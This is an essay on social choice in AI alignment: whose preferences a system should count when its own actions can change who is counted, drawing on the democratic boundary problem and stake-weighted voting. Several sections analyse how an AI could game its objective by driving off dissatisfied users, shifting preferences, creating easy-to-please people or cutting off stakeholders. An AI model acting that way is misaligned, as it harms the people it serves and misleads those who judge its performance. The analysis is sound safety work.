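# Whose Preferences an AI System Should Count When It Can Change Who Is Counted

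## How an AI system could change whose preferences it counts

AI alignment is the field concerned with making AI systems act on people's aims and values. People disagree, so a designer who wants a system to serve more than one person has to decide how it should weigh their conflicting wishes. A common proposal is for the system to gather the preferences of everyone in some population, merge them into a single ranking, score or choice, and act on the result. Economists and political scientists call the merging step aggregation and study it in social choice theory. Elections are a familiar example. The people or other beings whose preferences an AI system counts form its electorate, whether or not they ever vote.

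An AI system that acts in the world may change whose preferences it counts. It may drive some users away or attract others, and a very capable system might affect who is born, who dies or how many copies of a digital mind exist. The people or minds it counts, its electorate, are then endogenous, meaning that membership depends on the system's own decisions. In an ordinary election, by contrast, officials draw up the register before anyone votes. A system with an endogenous electorate can score well on serving its members without serving anyone better, because the members have changed.

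### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Ordinary training of language models already aggregates some preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward model, a second network that predicts these judgments, and train the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method assumes one true reward function behind all the judgments. When raters disagree, fitting that function merges their preferences by a rule that is hard to inspect.

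The same votes can produce different winners under different voting rules. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its six ballots to the voters' second choices, after which A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which forms a cycle, so the rule discards the narrowest majority, A's over B, and B wins.

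In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) describes three choices that a designer has to make. Standing is who or what belongs to the group whose values count, measurement is how the system finds out what those values are, and aggregation is how it combines them. Baum illustrates the first two with a self-driving car that has to trade speed against energy use. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, they have standing and the people who live with the pollution do not. If the occupant is an environmentalist who drives fast, the car will speed if it learns from her driving but save energy if it gives her a questionnaire, and either method could be defended as a measure of what she values. Baum illustrates aggregation with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Tay adjusted its speech with each exchange, so people could in effect vote as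 often as they liked, and a small group of persistent users taught it obscenities.

Designers cannot settle these matters by aggregating preferences, because they must settle them first. Before asking a population whether farm animals should have standing, for example, a designer must choose whether to consult humans alone or to include some estimate of what the animals want, and that choice already answers the question. Baum describes the difficulty as one of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote", and notes that women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. He concludes that designers cannot escape ethical decisions by handing them to society. He thinks their wish to avoid imposing their own values still matters, but that it can only reduce how much they impose.

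Technical work on aggregating preferences tends to take as given whose preferences are included. Conitzer and colleagues assume a "stakeholder population" of people the system will affect and ask how to sample it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models an AI system as a function from stakeholders' stated preferences to outcomes. It excludes the company that controls the system from the stakeholders, which is a decision about whose preferences count.

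*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes rules that tie each group's influence to its share of the evaluators. One rule limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under that limit, a group can guarantee that its favourite wins only if it makes up the whole evaluating population. The limit protects against misreporting, but not against a group that can increase its own share or reduce everyone else's, because the rule takes the shares as given.

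### The boundary problem

Democratic theorists met the same circularity long before AI researchers did. They call the people entitled to take part in a collective decision the demos, and the difficulty of deciding who belongs to it the boundary problem. After the First World War, the US president Woodrow Wilson hoped to redraw Europe by letting peoples choose their own governments. In 1956, the British lawyer Ivor Jennings called this doctrine of self-determination ridiculous, because "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people".

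Anthony Whelan (1994), in *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement*, defends Wilson against the charge of incoherence but grants that the principle of self-determination contains no test for drawing borders. The peacemakers drew them differently in different places. In Schleswig, between Germany and Denmark, they held a plebiscite in small units and drew the new border to follow the local majorities. The new Czechoslovak state took in border areas where most inhabitants were German, which made those Germans a minority in the larger unit from the start.

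The term "boundary problem" comes from a different Whelan, the political scientist Frederick Whelan, in 1983. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, quotes his conclusion that democracy, as a method by which a group governs itself, "cannot be brought to bear on the logically prior matter" of who makes up the group. A referendum on who should take part would require an earlier decision about who may vote in it, and so on without end.

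Arrhenius gives the example of the Good Friday Agreement, which went to a referendum in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the British government acted for the people of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have wanted a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have regarded either boundary as a kind of international gerrymander. Both could be sincere democrats. Smaller decisions raise the same problem. When Stockholm voted on a congestion charge, only city residents could vote, and many people thought suburban commuters should have had a vote too.

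Frederick Whelan, and later the political theorist Robert Dahl, inferred that democratic theory cannot solve the problem. Arrhenius disagrees. He distinguishes democracy as a method of deciding from democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power. Because of the regress, the method cannot determine who should be included, but we may still be able to use an ideal to identify the right group, much as we can use a moral theory to judge a voting rule without voting on the theory. Valentini is more sceptical. In *Who Should Decide?*, she argues that the best-known candidate principles fail as general rules for allocating a say, and that the search for a single democratic principle is misguided. The regress does not settle this dispute. It shows only that the case for any electorate must rest on something other than that electorate's approval.

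Most states inherited their boundaries from wars, dynasties and accident, and seldom have to justify them from scratch. The designer of an AI system has no inherited boundary and must choose whose preferences the system counts. Once the system is running, its own actions may undo that choice.

### A worked example

Suppose a system has 100 members, of whom 60 want option A and 40 want option B. It can provide only one option and provides A, so 60% of the members are satisfied. The system could raise that figure by improving the service, for example by adjusting A so that 20 of the B-supporters also like it. Changes in membership can also raise the figure, even if the service stays the same.

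| What happens | Members satisfied | Members counted | Share satisfied | Share of the original 100 satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| A improves and wins over 20 B-supporters | 80 | 100 | 80% | 80% |
| 20 B-supporters leave | 60 | 80 | 75% | 60% |
| 100 copies of A-supporters join | 160 | 200 | 80% | 60% |

A system that maximises the number of satisfied members gains nothing when B-supporters leave, since the number stays at 60. It gains only by adding A-supporters. A system that maximises the share of satisfied members can gain either way. If *a* members are satisfied and *b* are dissatisfied, the share is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Removing *r* dissatisfied members raises it to *a*/(*a* + *b* − *r*), and adding *k* satisfied ones raises it to (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *k*).

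Removing dissatisfied members raises the share who support A more efficiently than adding new supporters does. Reaching 75% takes either 20 departures or 60 new A-supporters, and additions can never bring the share to 100% while any dissatisfied member remains.

Counting the original 100 throughout keeps the figure at 60% after either change in membership, because the 20 who left still count as dissatisfied and the copies do not count. The last column of the table therefore distinguishes a better service from a change in who is counted, whereas the ordinary share is 80% both when the option improves and when a hundred copies are added.

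Changing the membership can also change which option the system provides. If 25 of the 60 A-supporters are removed, the 40 B-supporters outnumber the remaining 35, and a system that follows the majority switches to B. Removing 21 would have been enough. The number of satisfied members falls from 60 to 40, and their share falls from 60% to about 53% (40 of 75). Neither kind of maximiser gains from this change, but the B-supporters do.

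### Who changes the electorate, and how

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys ways to skew the choices of an AI system that follows society's aggregate values. Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes those values so that the resulting choice suits the actor better. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include both the campaign for women's suffrage and voter suppression, so calling an action manipulation in this sense doesn't condemn it. Baum holds that telling good manipulations from bad requires an ethical standard from outside the aggregate.

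He sorts manipulations by whether they affect the rules built into the system (its design) or what happens when the system applies those rules (its implementation).

| | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None: Baum treats all tampering with aggregation as a matter of design |

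A designer can manipulate whose preferences a system counts without appearing to cheat. Several rules of standing, such as counting all moral subjects or only those alive now, have respectable arguments behind them. The designer can work out which rule would produce the result he or she wants and then cite the arguments for it. Baum calls this choosing "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason". Outsiders can also manipulate the design by hacking the system or deceiving the engineers who build it.

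Manipulation of the implementation changes the facts to which the rules apply but leaves the rules alone. Baum imagines two countries, one that invests in AI and one that invests in weapons. The first builds a powerful system that serves the aggregate values of all living humans. The second kills everyone in the first, and the system then serves the attackers' values. It is still following its rule, because the rule counts only people who are alive.

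His milder examples include the Ku Klux Klan using violence to keep Black Americans from voting, telling political rivals the wrong date for an election, and refusing employees time off to vote. Policies on births can change the future membership, and he cites forced sterilisation and Israel's efforts to maintain a Jewish majority through fertility policy. If AI systems themselves had standing, copying software onto new hardware might change the membership much faster. Someone could also feed the system doctored inputs, so that it misjudges who has standing or what they value.

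In nearly all of these examples, a person or a government changes the electorate. Outsiders, such as the attacking country or a hacker, do so to get the system to do what they want. Designers who choose an electorate to suit themselves have the same kind of aim, but they act before any count and have the authority to do so. Baum remarks only in passing that a system may itself reward such behaviour. Yet a system pursuing its own objective can change the electorate to raise its score, even when nobody wants that result. In the worked example, removing 25 A-supporters pleases those who favour B but lowers the score, while the departure of 20 B-supporters raises the score without changing what the system does.

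Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe an article recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users in ways that make their clicks easier to predict. For example, it might show inflammatory articles that appeal to readers with extreme views and alienate moderate ones. In their toy simulation of a news service, the audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. They had built the tendency to drift into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how often this happens on real platforms. They found that the drift was faster under a training method that repeatedly replaces the worst-scoring recommenders with copies of the best.

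Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same incentive in a far more capable agent. The agent maximises an average, Σ*u*<sub>d</sub>/|*D*|, where *D* is a set of humans and *u*<sub>d</sub>, a number between 0 and 1, is the value that person *d* places on a possible future. If every *u*<sub>d</sub> is either 0 or 1, the average is the share satisfied in the worked example. If *D* contains whoever is alive in the future that the agent brings about, the agent can raise the average by creating people who are easy to please. The deaths of people who are hard to please also raise it, if the dead drop out of *D*. Hibbard's agent therefore evaluates its options using the humans who exist when it decides.

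### Changing members and changing minds

A system can also raise its score by changing what its existing members want. If it persuades 20 of the 40 B-supporters to want A, 80 of the 100 members are satisfied. Fixing the list of members doesn't prevent this, because a count of the original 100 also shows 80%. Hibbard deals with the two problems separately. His agent fixes the set of people at the moment of decision, and it also evaluates possible futures by the values those people hold at that moment, so it cannot gain by changing those values.

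A large literature covers how AI systems influence people's preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) study a recommender system's incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They suggest treating changes in preferences as safe if they would have happened without the system. It is hard to say which influences are acceptable, because teaching and honest argument also change minds. Changing who is counted raises the separate question of whose preferences should count in the first place.

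The two kinds of change can occur together, as when inflammatory articles drive off some readers and harden the views of others, but they can be measured separately. In their simulation, Krueger and colleagues measured change in the audience by comparing the current mix of user types with the initial mix, and change in opinions by comparing each type's current interests with its initial interests. Baum's examples also include both kinds of change. Forced assimilation by a government changes the values of people who are still counted, while killing and sterilisation change who is counted.

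## The view that everyone affected should count

The all-affected principle is the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It has a precedent in the Roman maxim, found in the Justinian Code, that what touches all must be approved by all. In 1970 Robert Dahl called it "very likely the best general principle of inclusion" that anyone would find, but a few pages later he worried that it had opened Pandora's box. A Latin American friend had suggested to him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because those elections affected his country so much. Robert Goodin, who had by then taken the principle as far as it would go, retells the story in *Studies on the Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2022), a collection edited by Paul Bowman.

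### Goodin's argument

Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, begins by asking whether it matters how a democracy chooses its members. If democratic theory sets no standard for this, a state can exclude people by race, sex or religion and still be a democracy. Theorists would then have to count white-ruled Rhodesia and the Soviet Union as democracies, which most of them refuse to do.

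Most states base membership on nationality, which usually rests on shared territory or history. Goodin thinks these matter because people who live close together or have a common past tend to affect one another's interests. He considers them unreliable stand-ins for interlinked interests, so he proposes using the interests themselves. In his example, a fishing quota binds only the fishermen of the country that passes it but also affects foreign fishermen. The rival all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those bound by the rules, would leave the foreign fishermen out.

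Goodin argues that the obvious reading of "affected", as "actually affected", is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and what they decide depends on who votes. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) illustrates this with a choice between one option that would change only A's situation and another that would change only B's.

Suppose one option affects only A, the other affects only B, and each would benefit the person it affects. If A alone votes, A chooses the option that affects A, so the electorate turns out to have been correct. The same is true if B alone votes. Both electorates pass the test, so whoever decides which one votes determines the result. Now suppose each option would harm the person it affects. If A alone votes, A chooses the option that harms B, so B should have voted instead. Likewise, if B alone votes, A should have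 voted. If both vote, either outcome affects only one of them, so no electorate passes the test.

Lagerspetz's own formulation of the principle counts those who are *likely* to be affected. This reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because who is likely to be affected depends on which option is likely to win.

Goodin's solution is to count everyone who could possibly be affected, meaning anyone whose position would differ from the status quo under any possible outcome. A and B both vote, and nobody has to know the result in advance. However, the possible outcomes depend on the agenda, which someone has to set and which could include almost anything. As Lagerspetz puts it, a dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could always have gone to another, so everyone has a potential interest in every decision. Goodin accepts this, writing that in principle almost everybody should have "a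 vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

He doesn't think this is practical. One fallback is to let each electorate decide only matters in which its own members have a direct interest. Another is international law under which states compensate the outsiders they affect.

### Is the principle workable?

Lagerspetz thinks Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries, because on this reading the ideal has no boundaries. Any practical arrangement needs some, so they have to come from another principle.

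Goodin replies that we can look for the feasible arrangement closest to the ideal. Arrhenius similarly defends the principle by comparing it to utilitarianism, which can justify practical rules even if nobody can calculate total utility. Lagerspetz answers that utility at least has a single scale, so we can tell which of two rules does better. We have no comparable way to tell whether a national vote is closer than a town vote to a vote of all humanity. The reasons against holding the world vote may also be reasons against the national one. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model* (2007), adds that including only some of the affected may bias the result in their favour, in which case it might be better to include none.

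Goodin and Lagerspetz also disagree about whether an electorate can be too large. Suppose a decision affects 1,000 people, but a million unaffected people also vote. Goodin argues that the million have no interest at stake, so their votes will be random and cancel out. But random votes seldom cancel exactly. With a million of them, the margin between the two sides has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, so even a unanimous group of 1,000 would lose about one time in six. If the million lean against the group by as little as 50.1% to 49.9%, their margin is 2,000 votes and the group loses even if it is unanimous. Lagerspetz expects such leanings, because people vote on trivial or mistaken interests, old prejudices and preferences about how others should live. That seems right, so adding unaffected voters can allow them to outvote the people a decision affects.

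### Weighting votes by stakes

Unequal votes are one way to include many people without letting them outvote those most affected. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it, so that everyone with a stake has some power and no one else has any. A person's stake is the difference the decision makes to his or her interests, understood as human flourishing, so feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself give someone a stake.

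*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) describes three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters greatly to one of them and slightly to the other two. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Proposal Z | If all three pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on A | +5 | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| Effect on B | −1 | +5 | −1 | +3 |
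| Effect on C | −1 | −1 | +5 | +3 |
| Equal votes | Fails, 1 to 2 | Fails, 1 to 2 | Fails, 1 to 2 | |
| Votes weighted by stakes | Passes, 5 to 2 | Passes, 5 to 2 | Passes, 5 to 2 | |

Equal votes defeat every proposal, although all three voters would be better off if all the proposals passed. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call this kind of case the paradox of the referenda, and they use a theorem to show how weights remove it. Let *I*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) be how well option *x* serves the interests of person *i*, on a scale that allows comparison between people. Let *f* be an increasing function that can flatten out as interests rise, so that a gain to a badly off person counts for more. In a choice between *x* and *y*, person *i*'s vote has weight |*f*(*I*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)) − *f*(*I*<sub>i</sub>(*y*))|. If everyone votes in their own interests, *x* wins exactly when the sum of *f*(*I*<sub>i</sub>(*x*))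 over all voters exceeds the sum of *f*(*I*<sub>i</sub>(*y*)).

In the proof, each vote's weight is the size of the person's gain or loss, and its direction shows whether they gain or lose, so adding up the weighted votes adds up the gains and losses. Every option therefore has a total, and majorities cannot form a cycle. The weights must be recalculated for each pair of options, because a person may care a lot about the choice between A and B but very little about the choice between B and C.

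Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that we may still need a vote even if we can measure stakes this well, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which way they want it to go.

A more basic objection is that democracy means one person, one vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think equal respect requires equal power only when stakes are roughly equal, as they take them to be in national elections. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes put the people with the most to lose under the control of people who barely care. They reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, because knowing more about an issue doesn't give anyone a right to represent other people's interests.

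Weighting by stakes could also give the rich more votes, since they own more things that decisions affect. Angell and Huseby accept that this will sometimes happen, but they reply that money at stake is a poor measure of interests, so a small group about to lose a site central to its traditional way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with a large investment. Goodin and Tanasoca would instead give every person the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Part of a person's power would come from the strength of the state where they vote. Angell and Huseby object that a French and a Swedish voter with identical interests in Australia's border rules would then get unequal votes on them, because France is more powerful than Sweden.

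### Warren's standard of justice

Mark Warren drops the assumption that having a say means having a vote. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), he treats the principle as a standard of social justice for judging institutions. He counts only effects on a person's chances of self-development (building the capacities needed to realise one's potential) and self-determination (governing one's life, alone and with others). Lack of food, schooling or security counts, but failing to get a seat at a new film does not. The larger the effect, the stronger the person's claim to be included.

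A person can exercise such a claim by voting, but also through public argument, protest, a lawsuit, an advocacy group or the ability to leave. Warren thinks Goodin's conclusion follows only if every effect on a person gives them an equal entitlement, specifically a right to vote. Democracies already base many entitlements on need, such as schooling for school-age children and cancer treatment for people with cancer. When an effect has no responsible body, as with climate change, the principle is a reason to create one.

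Warren's account also addresses a complaint in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, that arguments for global democracy don't specify what is wrong with being affected. For Warren, the wrong is domination, oppression or the loss of the conditions for running one's own life. This makes his standard less precise. It can show that an institution ignores people it should hear, but not how much each of them should count, so a designer could not use it alone to aggregate preferences.

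### Nozick's suitors

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined several suitors who want to marry a person who loves someone else. That person's choice of whom to marry deeply affects the rejected suitors, but nobody thinks they should have a vote on it. If being affected does not entitle the suitors to a say, it is unclear why it should entitle people to one in other cases.

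Warren replies that the point of democracy is self-government among moral equals, and that a group which imposes a spouse on someone violates this ideal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey regard individual rights as an application of their principle, because rights typically protect matters in which only one person has a stake. That works for freedom of thought but less well for marriage, where the suitors also have a stake. If the couple's stakes are 10 each and each suitor's is 1, then 21 suitors can outvote them.

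Blocking this result requires denying that the suitors' disappointment is the kind of effect that counts. Arrhenius does so in his chapter of Bowman's collection, where he writes that he should have no power over what you read, even if it disgusts him so much that his well-being suffers badly. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, instead limits what people may vote on. He argues that democracy's own logic requires this limit even in an ideal world, where there need be no limit on who votes.

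These replies answer the suitors objection, but each relies on a prior judgment about which interests deserve protection. Whoever makes that judgment for an AI system has a large influence on whose preferences it counts.

### Resistance to manipulation

The "actually affected" version is the easiest to exploit, because choosing the outcome also determines whose preferences count. A system that seeks the approval of those it affects can pick a project that affects only people who will welcome it. It can also refuse to act. A service that turns an applicant away leaves that person's situation unchanged, so on a strictly causal reading the refusal has affected nobody and the applicant's wishes don't count.

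Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that, once the weights are set, their rule is no more open to manipulation than simple majority voting, and that voters do best to vote sincerely. But an AI system that can change people's stakes can also manipulate the result by changing the weights. Suppose a system manages a reservoir for ten farms. Six want the water released early and have a stake of 1 each; four want it late and have a stake of 2 each. Late release wins by 8 to 6. If the system first cuts off two of the late farms for good, they no longer have a stake in the timing, and early release wins by 6 to 4. The system could also fill in the wells of the six early farms, making them depend on the reservoir. If that doubled their stakes, early release would win by 12 to 8.

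Drilling good wells for two of the late farms would affect the vote in the same way as cutting them off, but it could help them, so a farm's loss of weight doesn't prove manipulation. A better test is whether the farms had a say in the earlier step, in which their stakes were very high. Stake weighting protects people if it covers every act that changes their stakes, but a system can evade it by treating the cut-off as routine management and putting only the timetable to a vote.

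Angell and Huseby identify a feedback loop in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's scheme. Badly off people may vote for a leader whose policies make them worse off, which increases the weight of their votes and helps the leader win again. The weight does increase under the formula. If *f* is the square root, for example, a person at level 16 who stands to gain 9 has a vote of weight √25 − √16 = 1. If that person falls to level 0, the same gain has a weight of √9 − √0 = 3. The leader benefits only if these voters misjudge their interests, and the theorem assumes they don't.

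Goodin and Tanasoca's fixed allowance of voting power is harder to inflate. A provider that makes people dependent may lead them to use more of their allowance on its decisions, but that leaves them less for other decisions. The number of people still matters, since each newcomer gets a full allowance.

The group that counts is hardest to shrink under the "possibly affected" version. A refused applicant and a farm that is cut off both keep their say, because the decision could have gone the other way. An operator might leave unwelcome options off the agenda, but Goodin gives everyone a vote on the agenda too.

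This protection has to cover the whole sequence of decisions. In Baum's example, a country kills its rivals so that an AI system will serve only the survivors. The victims had an enormous stake in whether the attack took place, but once they are dead, hardly any later decision can affect them. A system that counts only those who could be affected by the decision at hand will drop them. To keep them in the count, it would have to include in every later decision everyone who could have been affected before anyone acted.

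Warren's standard does not rely on a total that someone could inflate. People who depend on a provider have a claim on it, and cutting off their water would itself affect an essential interest. The standard is vulnerable because an operator could try to influence the judgment of which interests are essential.

### People who do not yet exist, and people who have died

One objection to the all-affected principle is that it demands the impossible, because many decisions affect people who have not been born and so cannot vote. Tännsjö answers that political decisions hardly affect such people at all. Policies change who meets whom and when children are conceived, so after a few generations a different policy would have produced different people. Those who will exist would therefore not have been better off under another policy. Even careless disposal of nuclear waste doesn't make them worse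 off than they would otherwise have been, provided their lives are worth living. Tännsjö thinks such disposal may still be wrong, but for reasons other than the interests of particular people.

This argument doesn't cover people who will exist whatever we choose, including many of those born soon after a decision. A common proposal is to appoint representatives for them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give suitable trustees the voting share of people who can't represent themselves. That could reward people for acquiring more wards, but on the main political issues Brighouse and Fleurbaey would spread the representation of children over the whole electorate, so parents wouldn't gain votes by having more children.

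The philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, who in 1983 proposed representatives for future generations, pointed out that lawyers and trustees of estates already represent the dead. Tännsjö finds the comparison unconvincing for politics because neither future people nor the dead can hold their representatives to account. Lagerspetz holds that having a say requires the ability to act politically, so a spokesman for the unborn may improve a decision but does not let them take part in it. His condition also excludes the dead.

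Whether a decision can affect the dead depends on what counts as an interest. If only experiences matter, nothing that happens after death can affect the person who died. If it matters whether a person's desires are fulfilled, the living can harm the dead, for example by ignoring a will.

### When a choice determines who will exist

Tännsjö compares a policy that leads to ten billion very happy people with one that leads to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If only the people who come to exist get a vote, each population would approve the policy that created it. A system using the "actually affected" version could therefore justify either policy. If every possible person gets a vote, the eleven billion outvote the ten billion.

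Weighting votes by stakes reverses that result, but only until the larger population grows further. In his chapter of Bowman's collection, Arrhenius gives every possible future person a "guardian angel", a proxy who votes for whatever is best for that person. If existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing, a person who would exist under only one option has a stake equal to their welfare under that option. The weighted vote then ranks options by total welfare, as total utilitarianism does.

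Suppose the ten billion have a welfare of 100 each, so that their votes weigh 1,000 billion in total, and the others have a welfare of 1. More than 1,000 billion of the others would outvote them. If eight billion people alive today would also lose 50 each, the required number rises to 1,400 billion, but some number is always enough. The underlying judgment is that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius notes that the result can be taken as a refutation of this kind of representation or as a new argument for accepting the conclusion. If a system could create minds easily, this kind of representation would mean that the wishes of existing people could always be outweighed.

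If existence cannot be better or worse for a person than non-existence, those who would exist under only one of the two options have nothing at stake. The decision then belongs to the people who would exist either way, and Arrhenius expects that in practice this means people now alive. An AI system therefore can't win a vote by promising to create supporters. But if it would create people with miserable lives, their interests don't count as votes against it either.

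Applied to such a choice, Warren's standard implies that possible people have no claim to be created, because they have no lives to govern, but have full claims once they exist. Tännsjö would settle such choices by a vote instead of a count of interests. The present generation would vote on what is morally right, in the hope that a majority of reasonably competent judges will find the answer.

Leaving possible people out of the count protects existing people for only one decision at a time. A system could create a million contented people if few existing people objected. In the next decision, those new people would exist whichever option the system chose, so their interests would count in full and they could outvote the people who were there before them.

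## The view that those bound by the decisions should count

In 1970 Robert Dahl thought the all-affected principle was the best available, but he later adopted a narrower one. In 1979 he wrote that anyone who has to live under a government's laws has "an unqualified right to be a member of the demos". Ten years later he excluded "transients" and people proved incapable of caring for themselves. His criterion became known as the all-subjected principle, the view that everyone bound by a body's rules should have a say in making them.

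The argument for this view starts from Rousseau and Kant's idea that free people give laws to themselves, which implies that the people who make the rules should be the people who have to follow them. The political theorist David Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, adds that a body that can enforce its rules can dominate the people under it, and that a voice and a vote give them some protection, though never complete protection.

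Excluding women from the vote is wrong under both principles. The two differ over people whom a decision affects but doesn't bind, such as Goodin's foreign fishermen or people living just across the border from a new nuclear power station. Many theorists prefer the all-subjected principle because it leaves such people out, and so seems to give the vote to roughly the people who already have it, though whether it does depends on what "subject" means.

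### Legally obliged, coerced or ruled over time

In their chapter of Bowman's collection, Robert Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius work through the possible meanings of being bound by a decision. In the simplest, legal sense, you are subject to a law if a court could apply it to you. But most laws apply only under certain conditions, and there are two ways to read such a law. The narrow reading is *c* → O(*d*), where *c* is the condition, *d* is the required act and O means "is obliged to", so only people who meet the condition have a duty. The wide reading is O(*c* → *d*), so everyone has a duty to do *d* if they ever meet the condition.

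The US conscription law of 1917 required resident men aged 21 to 30 to register. The electorate depends on how we read each of the conditions of residence, age and sex.

| Condition of residence | Conditions of age and sex | Who votes on the law |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow | Men aged 21 to 30 in the United States |
| Wide | Wide | Everyone in the world |
| Narrow | Wide | Everyone in the United States |

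The mixed reading in the last row comes closest to real electorates. Goodin and Arrhenius object that this match depends on the assumption that only residents count, which the principle was supposed to show.

In a second, coercive sense, you are subject to a law if its enforcers could use force against you for breaking it. This electorate would still include people who live elsewhere. If Sweden banned online betting sites on its territory, the Swedish authorities could shut down a site that an Australian ran there from home. They could also use force against any tourist who broke the law while visiting. If its conditions are read narrowly, the coercive sense also excludes people who plainly have a stake. Only polluters face penalties under a pollution law, so they would vote on it but the people who drink the water would not.

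The third meaning also considers how long someone is subject to the law. A tourist has to obey the law for a fortnight, whereas someone who spends six months of every year in South Africa is much more fully subject to its laws. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* (2021) argues that a state needs democratic legitimation only towards those who are involuntarily and indefinitely subject to its coercion. Theuns, in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, similarly counts everyone permanently subject to the law, which includes long-term foreign residents and may exclude citizens who have moved abroad.

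Readings of this kind need a threshold. Miller suggested in 2009 that outsiders have a claim to a vote when a state applies a significant portion of its laws to them. But one act with ten clauses can impose the same duties as ten single-clause acts, so the number of laws is a poor measure, and a handful of laws with heavy penalties may matter more than hundreds of trivial ones. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find no way to say which laws matter enough except by asking how much they affect people. They also point out that a government can go to war or declare an emergency without passing a law. They conclude that being subject to a law is best treated as one way of being affected, and that the all-subjected principle needs the all-affected principle to supplement it.

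### Borders and the unbounded demos

Arash Abizadeh gives the coercive reading its most far-reaching application in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008). He argues that democratic theory requires a state to justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, through a process in which they can take part, and that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens. He concludes that a state must justify its border regime to both groups and has no right to decide the matter alone.

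Abizadeh adopts the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous life requires adequate mental capacities, an adequate range of options, and independence from another person's will. Coercion only sometimes damages the first two, but it always invades independence. Even a contented slave, whose master allows her plenty of good options, lives under the threat of punishment if she leaves.

Abizadeh distinguishes being subject to coercion from being actually coerced, in reply to the worry that it is odd to say a border coerces people who have no wish to cross it. P's threat subjects Q to coercion only if P tells Q that he will cause some outcome X if Q does some action A; Q thinks doing A and suffering X would be worse than neither; P makes the threat because he believes X gives Q a reason not to do A; and Q believes P can and will carry it out. Q is actually coerced only if Q also refrains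 from A, partly to avoid X. A state can also subject people to coercion without any threat, by authorising its agents to use force. On this account, a Zambian who has never considered moving to the United States and one who has crossed the border illegally are both subject to US border coercion.

He also argues that a democracy can't treat its membership as settled before politics begins. Drawing a boundary between members and non-members exercises power over both while taking away the non-members' voice. He concludes that the demos is "in principle unbounded". In *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012) he turns a related argument against cultural nationalism, which also bases legitimacy on a people's rule over itself and requires the people to be defined beforehand.

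Abizadeh uses the unbounded demos as a standard for judging institutions, not as a proposal for a majority vote of the whole world. People used the ideal of equal inclusion in a similar way to criticise democracies that denied women the vote. Citizens and foreigners might control a border jointly, or a global body might delegate control to individual states and justify this to everyone. Foreigners for whom entry matters little would have the weakest say, those who need entry to have a decent range of options would have a stronger one, and citizens would perhaps have the strongest.

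Defenders of closed borders often reply that a self-determining people must control its own membership. Abizadeh thinks this reply assumes an answer to which people is entitled to determine itself. He imagines two states and five groups of equal size. Groups A and B want to live together without C. C wants to join D and E, who don't want it. If D and E control their border alone, the wishes of two groups override those of three. But he allows that a vulnerable minority may sometimes need the power to close its borders, to keep newcomers from dominating it.

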